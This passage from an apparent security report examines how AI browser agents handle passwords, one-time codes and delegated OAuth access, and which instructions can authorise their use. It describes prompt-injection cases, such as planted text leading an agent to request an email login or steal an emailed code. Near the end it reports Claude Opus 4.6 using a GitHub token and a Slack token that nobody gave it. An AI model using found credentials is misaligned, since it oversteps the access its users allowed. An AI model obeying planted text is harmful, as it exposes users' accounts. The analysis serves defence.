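The dots version differs from the Claude version in where the browser runs. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes each dot as having its own computer in the cloud. 1Password can encrypt the password on the way, but it has to end up in a page on a machine that OpenAI runs. 1Password's assurance about Claude, that secrets never pass through the agent provider's infrastructure, therefore can't apply to dots in the same sense. OpenAI promises only that the model isn't shown the password. That keeps the password out of the model's context, where planted text could be used to extract it, but the user has to trust OpenAI to protect it on that machine.

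ChatGPT Password Manager requires even more trust, because the company that runs the agent also keeps the passwords. In its December 2 announcements, OpenAI promised to hide passwords from the model when using 1Password, but didn't repeat the promise for its own manager. It would be surprising if OpenAI's manager did show passwords to the model. But Xcelcor found no help page for it and couldn't tell readers how to remove a login saved there.

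It is also less clear what stops a dot from signing in to a lookalike page. In Xcelcor's description, the user picks the login in 1Password, checks the website address there and approves it. If 1Password also refuses to fill a page whose address doesn't match, as it does with Claude, overlooking a wrong address does no harm. Otherwise, the user's attention is the main safeguard. A phone's own password manager raises a similar question, because the login page is open in a remote browser rather than on the phone.

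Even after a dot has signed in, OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money", and it designed dots to ask before a payment or a booking. Leaving password changes to the user is sensible because the agent would otherwise have to handle the new secret, and anyone who tricked it into making the change might lock the user out. OpenAI gives password changes and money transfers as examples, so users can't tell from them whether they must also take over to change a recovery email address, which could do similar damage.

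OpenAI (2026) uses a stricter form of the same design for payments. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with their face or fingerprint. The dot pays with a substitute for the card details, so neither the dot nor the merchant sees the real ones. This approval covers one purchase at a stated price, while approving a password gives the agent access to the whole account.

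### Approving by habit

As with push prompts, there is a danger that users will approve requests out of habit. 1Password's prompt is almost as easy to accept as a push prompt, since the software has already selected a login and the user only has to touch a sensor. Anthropic tells users to check each prompt, but that advice is hardest to follow when the prompts have become routine. This objection is plausible but so far only an argument, since neither company's documentation has figures on how often users refuse a request or approve one they should have refused.

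Approving requests out of habit may do less harm here. Attackers who had someone's password could trigger push prompts at any time, whereas 1Password accepts requests only from an agent that the user has paired with it. At least for Claude, website matching also means that approving a request on a lookalike page without thinking does not release any credentials.

An agent can still request a login for a genuine website when the task doesn't need it. Suppose an agent looking for a restaurant reads planted text and asks for the user's email login. The email site is genuine, so the address matches and every software check passes. Only the user can notice that finding a restaurant doesn't require their email. The reason shown in the prompt may not help them, because the agent wrote it after reading the planted text.

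Companies can ask users for permission less often, and OpenAI says that dots have become less likely to request permission that the user has already given. People may pay more attention to rare prompts, but each approval then covers more. Making approval slightly harder for email and bank accounts might work better, for example by having the user pick the login from a list with nothing preselected.

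### What happens after the login

The largest risk 1Password accepts is that the agent acts inside the signed-in session. 1Password's guarantees cover storing, approving and filling the login. What the agent does on the website afterwards depends on the safeguards of the agent's developer. Cohen and Culea write that access ends with the task, but this can only mean access to the saved login, since the website may keep the agent signed in.

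Dots also stay signed in, so the user might approve only the first visit. Afterwards, users can check OpenAI's Activity view, which lists the steps a dot took, and the 1Password account's usage history, which records each release of a login. Both help users spot a problem, but neither would stop a dot from sending an email it shouldn't.

Another of Cohen and Culea's examples shows how much a single approval can cover. A small business owner asks Claude for a summary of revenue from Stripe, a payments company, and approves the use of their login. The task only requires reading figures, but Claude's session allows everything the owner's login permits, which may include issuing refunds or changing where the money goes. Anthropic's advice to keep its browser tools away from financial accounts seems to rule out this use.

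## The view that the agent may hold passwords and generate or read codes itself

Handoff and brokered fill both need a person at the first sign-in, even if only to touch a sensor. Suppose a company wants an agent to download invoices from forty suppliers' websites at 2 a.m. every day. With either method, someone would have to get up to approve the logins, or the company would have to wait until the office opens to get the invoices. Under the third view, the company gives the agent's software the passwords and a way to get the codes, and nobody approves individual logins.

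The main difference from brokered fill is that, after the initial setup, the agent can sign in whenever a task requires it, without asking for approval. In some of these products, separate software enters the password and the model never sees it, much as with 1Password for Claude. "Holding" a secret here therefore means being able to use it without asking, whether or not the model can read it.

### Work with nobody present

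*Two-Factor Authentication*, a guide from CloudCruise, which sells browser agents to businesses, illustrates a drawback of keeping a person involved. In CloudCruise's interactive mode, when the agent reaches a request for a code, it notifies the customer's application, which has to get the code from someone. If no code arrives within five minutes, the run fails.

Long sessions reduce the number of logins, but some websites end sessions quickly or ask for a new code every time. If all forty suppliers did this, someone at the company would have to supply 14,600 codes a year. That person would probably start supplying them out of habit, as happened with push prompts.

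The case is also stronger when the agent isn't standing in for an absent person. Aikido's *Handling Two-Factor Authentication (TOTP)* describes an agent that tests a customer's own application for security weaknesses. The customer supplies the authenticator key for a login to that application, and the agent uses it to compute codes during the test. The agent doesn't need to refuse to enter them, since the customer owns the application and wants the pages behind the login tested.

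Aikido's example also puts the password in the agent's written instructions, and so presumably in the model's context. This may be acceptable for a disposable test account, but it would be a bad habit anywhere else.

### How developers supply the codes

The simplest arrangement is to store the authenticator key with the password. Skyvern, another browser automation company, lets customers save both in one login record. When a website requires a code, the software computes one and enters it. CloudCruise recommends this too, and suggests that customers who get codes by text or email switch to an authenticator key where the website allows it. The agent then doesn't have to wait for a message, and the account no longer relies on texted codes, which NIST restricts.

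When a website offers only texted or emailed codes, Skyvern's customers can pass on each code by hand, set up automatic forwarding, or have the software request the code from their own server when the login needs it. Skyvern signs these requests, and the server must check each signature so that it doesn't give codes to anyone else. Skyvern has told customers who copied its sample checks before August 2026 to replace them, because one version accepted invalid signatures. It doesn't report that anyone exploited the mistake.

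A different arrangement gives the agent its own phone number and inbox. Giordano, in *How do AI agents handle 2FA / MFA?*, describes the version sold by Notte, which Giordano co-founded. Each agent gets a "digital identity" that combines a mobile number and inbox with a vault for passwords and authenticator keys. The agent works out from the page which kind of code the website requires, reads it from the right place and types it in. It can use the same identity to open new accounts and read account-recovery codes.

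Nylas, an email software company, offers a mailbox for the agent. In its sample design, a program filters incoming messages by sender and subject, then searches for a short number near words such as "code". If that fails, a language model reads the text, with instructions to return only the code. Nylas also advises developers to check that the message is recent and to limit retries, since repeated requests for codes look like an attack.

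The companies differ on whether to keep codes. Nylas tells developers never to log them, and CloudCruise discards the codes that its own numbers and inboxes receive. Skyvern keeps a history that includes the codes, so customers can check that the right run received the right one. Old codes are harmless, but anyone who can open that history during a login could presumably read a code that still works.

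A dedicated inbox has a security advantage, because an agent that can read only its own mail can't reveal a password reset message for its owner's bank account. The advantage is smaller when the inbox replaces the contact details on an existing account. CloudCruise lets customers replace the phone number or email address on file with one that it supplies, and can forward copies of the codes to staff. When the website then texts the account holder, the message goes to CloudCruise first. If the website also uses that number for account recovery, CloudCruise receives the recovery messages as well as the sign-in codes.

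In the third arrangement, the model calls a tool that fetches the current code. Browser Use makes open-source software for browser agents, and its guide *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents* includes a sample tool that gets the code from 1Password. The authenticator key stays in the vault, so the model sees only one short-lived code. The sample also restricts the tool to Google's web addresses, which should make it harder for text planted on another site to trigger the tool.

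However, the code enters the model's context. To avoid this, Browser Use also lets the model write a placeholder, which the software replaces with the real password or a new code while filling in the form. The guide says the agent never sees the actual credentials, but that is true only when placeholders are used.

The risk also depends on how much a tool returns besides the code. Browser Use's sample for emailed codes gives the model the full text of a message, which could include planted instructions. H Company, which makes a similar tool, has the developer's program read the inbox and pass on only the code or sign-in link. This seems clearly safer, since the model doesn't need the rest of the email. By default, H Company's tool asks a person for the code, and developers have to choose the inbox option for unattended runs.

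### When one theft yields both factors

Suppose a thief copies a company's record for one supplier, which contains both the password and the authenticator key. The thief can sign in immediately or days later, using the key to compute a current code. No text message or prompt alerts anyone at the company. If the company changes only the password, the thief can still generate codes and needs only the new password to sign in again.

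If the key is only on the bookkeeper's phone, the same theft still yields the password, but the website also requires a code, which the thief is very unlikely to guess. The thief would have to get the phone or trick the bookkeeper into giving up a code.

| What the thief obtains | Key stored with the password | Key only on a separate phone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login record | Password and every future code | Password only |
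| The password, from a leak elsewhere | Password only | Password only |
| The unlocked phone | Neither factor | Codes only |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the record and the key on the phone each have a 1 in 100 chance of being lost in a given year. If the two losses are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Storing the key with the password raises that chance to 1 in 100. The real difference is probably smaller, because the losses may be related. For example, a thief who has the password knows whose phone to target.

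CloudCruise protects both passwords and the authenticator key with "envelope encryption", in which one key encrypts the record and another encrypts that key. This helps against someone who steals only the encrypted files, but it doesn't restore the separation between the two factors. The agent has to be able to use both without a person present, so an intruder who gains the agent's access can presumably use them too.

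A stored authenticator key still gives some protection because a thief who got the password from a leak elsewhere can't produce a code, as the table's second row shows. So if a company has to run an agent unattended, storing the key is better than turning off the second factor. A person who keeps both the password and the key in a password manager makes much the same compromise.

A middle option is to keep the two factors in separate systems with separate administrators. Skyvern can request codes from the customer's server, so it can hold the password while the server holds the authenticator key. Someone who copied Skyvern's records would then get only the password. An intruder who controlled Skyvern's software might still be able to request codes, but only until the customer shut off the server. This is less secure than keeping the key on a phone, but the agent can sign in at night without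 anyone having to wake up to help.

Giving the agent its own phone number doesn't by itself separate the factors. Notte attaches the number, the inbox and the vault to one identity, so anyone who took over the developer's Notte account could probably reach all of them. Giordano says phones, inboxes and authenticator apps are outside the browser "by design" and presents this as an obstacle for agents, but it is also a safeguard, because someone who takes over the browser doesn't automatically get the codes.

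### An assistant that can read the user's texts

In these products, a developer deliberately gives the agent a way to get codes. A general assistant can gain the same ability as a side effect of another feature. For example, a user may install OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin just to look up an address or catch up on a group chat. If their Mac also receives the texts sent to their phone, ChatGPT can find their sign-in codes too.

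OpenAI has published several limits on the plugin, but none that specifically covers codes. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, ChatGPT by default asks for approval before sending a message, and workspace administrators can disable the plugin. OpenAI told Sataua (*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, 2026) that the user has to install the plugin and grant it several permissions, that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request specifically seeks information from them, and that message content stays on the Mac by default.

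These limits prevent ChatGPT from browsing messages unprompted, but it can still see codes. A user who asks for a summary of today's texts is plainly asking for information from Messages, and those texts may include a code from the user's bank. It is less clear whether a request to sign in to a website would also allow ChatGPT to look for the code.

OpenAI's guidance for its desktop agent, written before the plugin came out, tells users to avoid tasks that require secrets unless they are present and can approve each step. This is sensible, but it relies on the user to follow it. OpenAI imposes firmer limits elsewhere. For example, the agent can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's security prompts.

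The approval step for outgoing messages should help prevent an agent from relaying codes, since the user might notice a code in a draft to a stranger. But The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that users can turn the step off, and that OpenAI has acknowledged certain tasks can disable it. The step also doesn't apply when an agent types a code into a web page.

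The plugin needs a Mac permission called Full Disk Access. Proton, which sells a competing assistant, notes that this permission also covers Mail and Safari history. The Mac's permission system therefore wouldn't stop the ChatGPT app from reading emailed codes too, although OpenAI built the plugin only for Messages.

Other companies offer similar features. Anthropic's *Read and Send iMessages* (2026) describes an extension, added in March, that lets Claude read a Mac user's messages. A separate plugin for Claude Code reads the Mac's message database directly. The plugin's access controls let the user decide who can reach the assistant, not which texts it can read. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported in August that Apple planned to give Siri the same ability in the fall.

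Companies could reduce this risk by hiding codes from the model unless the user asks for one. iPhones already detect one-time codes in text messages and offer to fill them in, so a filter seems feasible. It would make mistakes, perhaps hiding a parcel collection code, but the user could easily correct them. Apple also supports codes tied to a particular website, which make it harder to enter a code on a phishing page. An agent that reads the message and types the code itself could lose this protection unless its software also checks that the page's address matches the one in the message.

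A filter on messages wouldn't cover email, from which researchers used planted text to steal a code through the Comet browser.

### For which accounts the case holds

The case for this view is strongest when the account belongs to the agent or exists for testing. Nobody else's identity is involved, and the operator can close the account if something goes wrong. Keeping the password and authenticator key together still makes theft easier, but the loss is limited to what the account contains. The potential loss grows if the operator reuses the password elsewhere or lets customer records build up in the account.

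It is reasonable for an agent to hold the password and generate or read the codes for a shared company account if whoever is responsible for the account agrees. The employee whose phone receives the codes may not have the authority to agree. For accounts that both agents and staff use, CloudCruise suggests its own phone numbers and inboxes, with forwarding. This is convenient, but if agents and staff share one login, the website's records may not show which of them changed a supplier's bank details. Giving the agent a separate login, with permission to download invoices but not to change payments, would make mistakes easier to trace and limit losses from theft.

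The case for this view is weakest for a private person's bank or email account. People can consent to risks with their own money just as a company can, but someone who stores their email password and authenticator key with an agent may not realise how much they are risking. Other websites send password resets to that inbox, so a thief who got into it could take over accounts that the agent never had permission to use. A bank login can lead to losses that the person can't recover, and a household has no administrator to notice an odd login overnight.

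Private tasks also rarely need a new login while the user is asleep. Most can wait until the user is available to provide a fingerprint, and an automatic payment can cover a regular bill. Tokens with limited permissions would be safer than a stored password where a bank or email service offers them. Even companies that sell unattended sign-in make exceptions. Giordano recommends that a person complete bank logins that require photo verification, and CloudCruise recommends asking the user for codes when a highly regulated service forbids changes to the second factor.

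Some private accounts need less caution. Someone who wants an agent to renew their library books overnight could reasonably let it hold the library password, as long as they don't use that password anywhere else.

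## The view that agents should have limited access of their own

An agent that signs in as a person gets a session in that person's name with all of the person's powers, whether the person, a password manager or the agent's own software enters the password. Supporters of delegated access think the agent shouldn't sign in as the person at all, no matter who handles the codes. They think it should have its own permission that names the agent, limits what it can do, expires, and can be revoked without a password change.

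NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, argues against giving agents the user's credentials: "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts." NIST's main objection is that sharing weakens accountability. The same problem arises when agents and staff share one company login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. It calls signing in as the user impersonation and argues for replacing it with delegation.

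Most people have already delegated access to software. Flanagan notes that anyone who has let an app see their calendar without giving it their password has probably used OAuth, a protocol nearly two decades old (*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, 2026).

### How an OAuth grant works

Suppose Maria wants an agent to plan a trip around her meetings, and the agent's developer has registered its software with her calendar service.

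1. The agent's software opens the calendar service's own permission page. It sends its identifier and a scope, which is a label for the access it wants. Here the scope is "read events".
2. Maria signs in on that page with her password and code, or with a passkey. None of this goes to the agent, provided that it isn't watching the browser at the time.
3. The service shows her which software is asking and what it wants to do.
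4. She approves, and the service sends her browser back to the agent's software with a temporary authorisation code. This is not a one-time code of the kind Maria types. It only lets the software collect its permission.
5. The software exchanges that code for an access token. To stop a thief from using an intercepted code, the software made up a random value v in step 1 and sent only its hash, H(v). Now it reveals v, and the service checks that the hash matches.
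6. The software attaches the token to each request. The service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers what the software is asking for.

The check in step 5 is called PKCE. According to South, it is mandatory in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading way to connect models to outside tools.

If Maria's token has the scope "read events" and expires at 3 p.m., the service should respond like this:

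| The agent's request | Response |
|---|---|
| Read Tuesday's events, 2:20 p.m. | Allowed |
| Delete a meeting, 2:25 p.m. | Refused, because the scope covers only reading |
| Change the account's recovery email, 2:30 p.m. | Refused, for the same reason |
| Read Wednesday's events, 3:05 p.m. | Refused, because the token has expired |

The service's refusal to change the recovery email shows the main security benefit of limited access. If a meeting invitation contained planted text telling the agent to change the recovery address, the model might believe it, but the service would still refuse. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, recommend enforcing limits on resources because these limits hold even when someone has tricked the model. They don't prevent every harm, since an agent that can read Maria's calendar can still tell a stranger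 where she will be on Tuesday.

OAuth also suits unattended work. Its designers wanted access to continue while the user was away, so a service can let the software renew an expired token without asking the user again. If all forty suppliers in the earlier example offered such access to their invoices, the company could download them at 2 a.m. without storing any passwords or authenticator keys.

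The token itself needs protection. Flanagan notes that many access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use, as with an ordinary session cookie. NIST warns that developers often leave tokens in configuration files and logs. DPoP reduces the risk by tying the token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief needs both. The software running the agent can also attach the token to requests without showing it to the model.

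Maria can normally withdraw the permission in her calendar settings without changing her password. The withdrawal may not take effect at once, because a service that checks only the expiry time would accept the old token until 3 p.m. Short token lifetimes are therefore useful even when withdrawal is easy.

### Putting the agent's name on the permission

An ordinary grant identifies the software that asked for access, but often only by a client ID, which South considers not informative enough for agents. The grant may not show the calendar service that an AI model is choosing the actions, or which of a company's many agents made a request.

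South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that vouches for people's identities. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, is new. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens and sets the scope and expiry of the delegation. If a different agent presented the delegation token with its own ID token, the reference wouldn't match.

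They use an invented case to show the value of the second token. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded assessment and produces a diagnosis from the written notes. The portal had no reason to intervene because the login indicated that the doctor was reading the file. If the agent had declared that it couldn't process video, the portal could have asked for a human review.

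The whitepaper describes a simpler version in which one access token names the user in a field called "sub" and the agent in a field called "act". The log can then show that the trip planner deleted a meeting on Maria's authority, rather than that Maria deleted it herself.

Identifying the agent can reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identification means for the people behind the agents. South acknowledges that records good enough for an audit could also let companies track someone across websites. South and colleagues raise the same concern about OpenID providers, which would see each service an agent visits.

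Setting the limits is also difficult because people give instructions in sentences, which have to be turned into lists that services can enforce. South and colleagues propose having a model do this. If a user writes that the agent can edit the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones, the model lists the permitted and forbidden folders, and the user checks the list before it takes effect. Ordinary software then enforces it. The researchers concede that the model's list could be wrong, that the user might not notice, and that an attacker could target the step that produces it with prompt injection. Despite these weaknesses, a list that someone can read and correct is better than a sentence that the model reinterprets every time.

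Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. If Maria's trip planner uses a hotel-booking agent, the second agent should get less access than the first, and the hotel's website should be able to trace the permission back to Maria. South calls withdrawing access in such chains a largely unsolved problem, since there may be no quick way to cancel tokens that agents have already passed on. One partial remedy is to limit each token to a fixed number of requests, such as five, which caps how often agents can use it before someone cancels it.

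### Which parts exist

Proponents disagree about how much new technology agents need. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by engineers who worked on a proposal called AIMS, argues that the existing standards already work at enormous scale and that the missing part is a guide to combining them. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) instead proposes a new protocol that would give every agent a cryptographic identity that any website could verify without prior registration. Under OAuth, GitHub doesn't recognize an identifier that Google issues to a piece of software, so the developer has to register with each service separately.

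The two sides seem to have different situations in mind. South finds that current methods work well inside one organisation, where an administrator controls both the agents and the services, but less well when an agent moves between different companies' systems. A computer-use agent that visits whatever website its user needs faces the second, harder situation. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, similarly finds that authentication is the most mature part, while delegation works only partly in simple cases and not at all for longer chains of delegation.

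Other work addresses particular gaps. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how an application could get a token for another company's service through an identity provider that the service already trusts for single sign-on. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) suggests standard fields for describing an agent and the chain of people and agents behind it. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two drafts from its AuthZEN group, one of which covers how to handle actions that need someone's approval before a system can permit them.

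The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, comes closest to addressing this report's question. In *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, it says it wants people to be able to let agents sign in for them without the agents holding "raw user credentials", and to be able to review and revoke that access. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group for this in April, along with payments work that draws on contributions from Google and Mastercard.

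NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a draft plan for a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. The plan drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for the talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, November 2026).

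| Work | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth access with the user's consent | In wide use |
| DPoP | Published specification |
| Parecki and colleagues' grant | Draft that the OAuth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted |
| AIMS | Began as a personal draft, now in an IETF working group |
| Hardt's AAuth | Personal draft, now an input to OpenID Foundation work |
| AuthZEN's two agent profiles | OpenID Foundation working group drafts |
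| FIDO's agent sign-in | Working group formed in April, still "in early phases" in August, according to NIST |
| NIST's project | Draft concept paper |
| South and colleagues' three tokens, OIDC-A | Proposals |

"Adopted" here means only that a working group has agreed to develop a draft, which may change a good deal or never become a standard. The field is also confusing, even for people who follow it closely. Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals are both called AAuth. South reported in 2025 that Microsoft, Okta and others were already rolling out identity products for agents, but that these products had limited ability to work together.

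### Websites with only a login page

An OAuth token usually gives access to an API, an interface that a service provides for other programs. A computer-use agent works through pages meant for people, which require a session cookie. South notes that such agents bypass API controls entirely, and that a website can hardly tell their clicks from the user's. So delegated access often means that the agent calls the API instead of using the browser for that task. If Maria's local water company has a login page but no API, she can't give the agent this kind of access.

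It is unclear how many services offer a suitable way to give agents limited access. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect models to tools and data. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, while 53 percent relied on fixed API keys, which typically don't expire and often give broad access. These figures are second-hand and cover open-source projects, so they are weak evidence about banks or airlines. But they suggest that developers often skip OAuth even when building specifically for AI.

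Proponents reply that a company can put a gateway in front of an older system, so that the agent presents a limited token and the gateway supplies the old credential. That works for systems the company controls, but not for outside websites such as the water company's. South and colleagues suggest that websites could direct agents to a separate entry point, and others are developing cryptographic proof that a visitor is an agent. Both approaches need the cooperation of website owners, who may prefer to refuse agents. NIST accepts that consumer services are the harder case and that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

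Until then, as with shared company accounts, a separate, restricted login can help if the water company lets Maria add a second user who can only view bills.

### Permissions that are too broad

The service decides which scopes exist and may offer only full access or none. NIST warns that moving to modern protocols doesn't by itself fix overly broad access. Giving the agent its own identity doesn't fix it either. Enterprise Security Tech, summarising guidance for organisations, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit log.

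A scope that sounds narrow can still be dangerous. An agent that can read email but not send or delete it can still read every emailed sign-in code and password reset link, so its developers still have to decide how it should handle codes, which delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. An email service could solve this by offering a scope that excludes such messages or covers only a chosen folder.

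NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more precise permissions. Software can use it to request something specific, such as one payment of up to $40 to a named company, instead of general access to payments. The extension works only with services that support it.

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that identifying an agent doesn't settle whether to give it access. Some proposals also try to record the purpose of the access. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of the contributions to FIDO's work, the user signs a statement of what they want to buy and later approves the particular basket. An agent can complete a pre-authorised purchase alone only if the purchase meets the signed conditions exactly. Such conditions are easier to set for shopping than for a task like "sort out my inbox", where nobody can list them in advance.

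### Approving the wrong request

If Maria uses a passkey, OAuth protects her password from a fake calendar site, but a malicious app can send her to the real site. The address is correct, her passkey works, and the page correctly shows that "Trip Helper" is requesting access to read her mail. If she approves, the app gets a valid token without stealing any secret. Changing her password afterwards may not cancel that token.

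Some services make this harder to spot by letting software register itself automatically. South describes automatic registration as a serious flaw in MCP's early approach because it creates clients with no link to a real developer or company. One proposed fix is for each client to publish its details at a web address that the service can check. This would help Maria only if the service used those details to block or flag unknown apps, since she can't be expected to investigate them herself.

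Frequent approval requests would make users less likely to consider each one carefully. South describes an agent that reallocates an advertising budget, making hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody could review them individually, so the whitepaper recommends that users approve a general policy, such as a spending limit, and that the system ask for approval only for unusual or risky actions. It suggests sending those requests to a separate device through a method called CIBA. *AI Identity* objects that CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents, which is a good reason to reserve it for rare decisions.

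Approving access on a separate device also addresses a problem specific to computer-use agents. An agent that controls a browser where Maria is already signed in may be able to click "Allow" itself, giving access to itself or to an app recommended by planted text. Hardt's draft lists an agent's control over the consent screen among its security concerns. If Maria had to approve access on her phone, the agent couldn't do it for her unless it could also operate the phone.

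Agents can also undermine delegation by asking for the password directly. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool request more information from the user during a task, and NIST warns that someone could use it to collect credentials. MCP's rules advise against this, and a proposed extension would send the user to a trusted web page instead, so that the secret doesn't pass through the agent's software. An agent working under delegated access has no reason to accept a password in a chat, and it should let the user click "Allow".

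## Whose instruction is enough: the user, the developer, the page or the website's owner

With delegated access, a service records what Maria has allowed her agent to do. An agent at an ordinary login page has no such record, so it has to work out whether the user's request, the developer's settings, the text on the page or perhaps a message from another agent permits it to use a password or one-time code.

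OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. These rankings determine who can direct the agent, but not who may access an account. For example, a user may be allowed to instruct the agent but have no right to the code they ask it to fetch.

### Who outranks whom

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by level. Root rules come first, and neither developers nor users can change them. System rules come next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Below these are guidelines, defaults that a developer or user can change. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, when two instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher one. The rules that nobody can override are few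 and mostly prohibitions.

This order has changed little between editions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which links to the December 18, 2025 edition, lists root, system, developer and user.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is less strictly hierarchical. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. It generally trusts them in that order, but an operator can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should treat instructions in a document, an email or a search result as information and not obey them.

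Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from completing "instructions from emails or web content", whatever permissions the user has given. This presumably means that Claude may not take on a new task from a page, but may follow the page's directions for the task it already has. Read literally, the rule would stop Claude from signing in anywhere, since "enter the code we sent you" is an instruction from web content.

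In the table below, the middle column summarises the published rules and the last column is inference.

| Source of the instruction | Standing under the published rules | What this implies for a secret |
|---|---|---|
| User in the chat | Below the developer, above anything on a page | Can approve the use of their own secrets, if the developer allows it |
| Developer's settings | Above the user | Can forbid a sign-in, but can't consent for the account holder |
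| Another agent | Its output has no authority by default | Can report an approval, but can't create one |
| Page or email | No authority by default | Can show that a login needs a code, but can't authorise one |
| Someone claiming to be support staff | The claim adds no authority | Should not receive a code from the agent |
| Website's terms | No separate rank | Can be a reason to stop and ask the user |

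These rules are instructions to a model, and planted text sometimes gets past them.

A developer's higher rank is a better basis for refusing an action than for consenting to one. Administrators of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can block specific websites even if a user has permitted them. But Claude needs the user's explicit permission to grant an authorisation, such as clicking "Allow" on an OAuth page, or to change its permission settings. It seems right to treat secrets the same way, so that either the developer or the user can stop a sign-in but only someone entitled to use the account can approve it.

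Messages from other agents are harder to judge because one agent may honestly pass on what a person said. Suppose Maria's trip-planning agent tells a second agent that she has approved using the code in her email. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat an approval passed on by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that someone approved. Authority can't grow as agents pass work down a chain. The report is probably enough for looking up a public timetable, but for an email login, the second agent should check with Maria or consult a record that the first agent couldn't have written.

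Someone claiming to be support staff may write in a website's chat window, where their messages are web content, or in the user's own conversation with the agent. Anthropic tells Claude to doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to be wary of appeals to urgency or special authority. The same caution makes sense for a supposed bank employee. A request for a code isn't always fraudulent, since some companies verify customers by texting them one and asking them to read it back. But the agent has little way to tell whether a request is genuine, so it should leave the exchange to the user, who can read out a code in a few seconds.

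### Three requests

A user who says "Log me in and use the code in my email" has the authority to ask for this, and has said both what to do and where to find the code. No general rule in either company's order of authority forbids it, but the product may. OpenAI's cloud browser has its own form for codes, and Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information.

Anthropic doesn't say explicitly whether the request counts as that permission. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, when the user has chosen to approve actions manually, Claude first proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. If the plan names the electricity company but not the email provider, Claude has to ask before opening the inbox. This published rule handles the request well because the user learns that logging in to the electricity company's website involves reading their email.

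The agent has to infer how far the request extends. The most natural reading is that it covers one code, sent by this website for the login the agent has just started, and not a search of the inbox for other codes. If the website rejects the password and offers to email a reset link, the agent should stop, even though the link would arrive in the same inbox. The user asked to get into the account, and a reset would change the password for everyone who uses it. But if the product allows the agent to read emailed codes and the website is genuine, refusing the original request would be needless.

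If a page states that a code must be sent before the agent can continue, the message could be an offer to send the user a code or an instruction for the agent to send a code somewhere else. Under the published rule, the page has no authority in either case, so any permission has to come from the task.

A user who asks the agent to download their electricity bill has implicitly asked it to log in, and pressing "send code" on the company's real website is an ordinary part of that. If the user asked only for the company's opening hours, a sign-in prompt is unrelated to the task, and the agent should report it. A request to sign in doesn't imply permission to send the code to another address or website. If a page contains an instruction to do that, the agent should refuse and tell the user what the instruction was.

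The order of authority helps least when a user asks the agent to obtain a code sent to another person's phone. The user outranks the page, and there may be no developer instruction that applies, but the other person isn't part of the conversation and hasn't agreed to anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what a user can have a model do to other people. Applying those limits to this request is an inference, because the published orders of authority don't address codes sent to someone else.

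A user may have an innocent reason to ask for a code sent to someone else's phone. A couple may share an electricity account with one phone number on file, or a colleague may have the office phone. But the agent can't verify the relationship, and someone trying to break into an account could make the same request. If the agent can also read the other person's messages, perhaps on a shared Mac, getting the code there would bypass the one person who could object.

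The agent should therefore decline to fetch the code and suggest that the user ask the other person for it. This is little extra work for an honest user, and the other person hears from someone they know and can ask what the code is for. For a shared account, adding the user's own phone number would avoid the problem next time.

### Credentials that nobody gave the agent

An agent may also use a secret it finds while working, even though nobody told it to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, describes two such cases from use inside the company.

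In one case, a user asked the model to tag a proposed code change on GitHub. The model knew it wasn't signed in, but instead of asking the user to sign in, it searched for a credential, found an access token that it knew belonged to a different user, and used it. In the other, the model had to query a knowledge base through Slack but had no tool for doing so. It found a Slack token on the computer and used it to send a message from the user's account.

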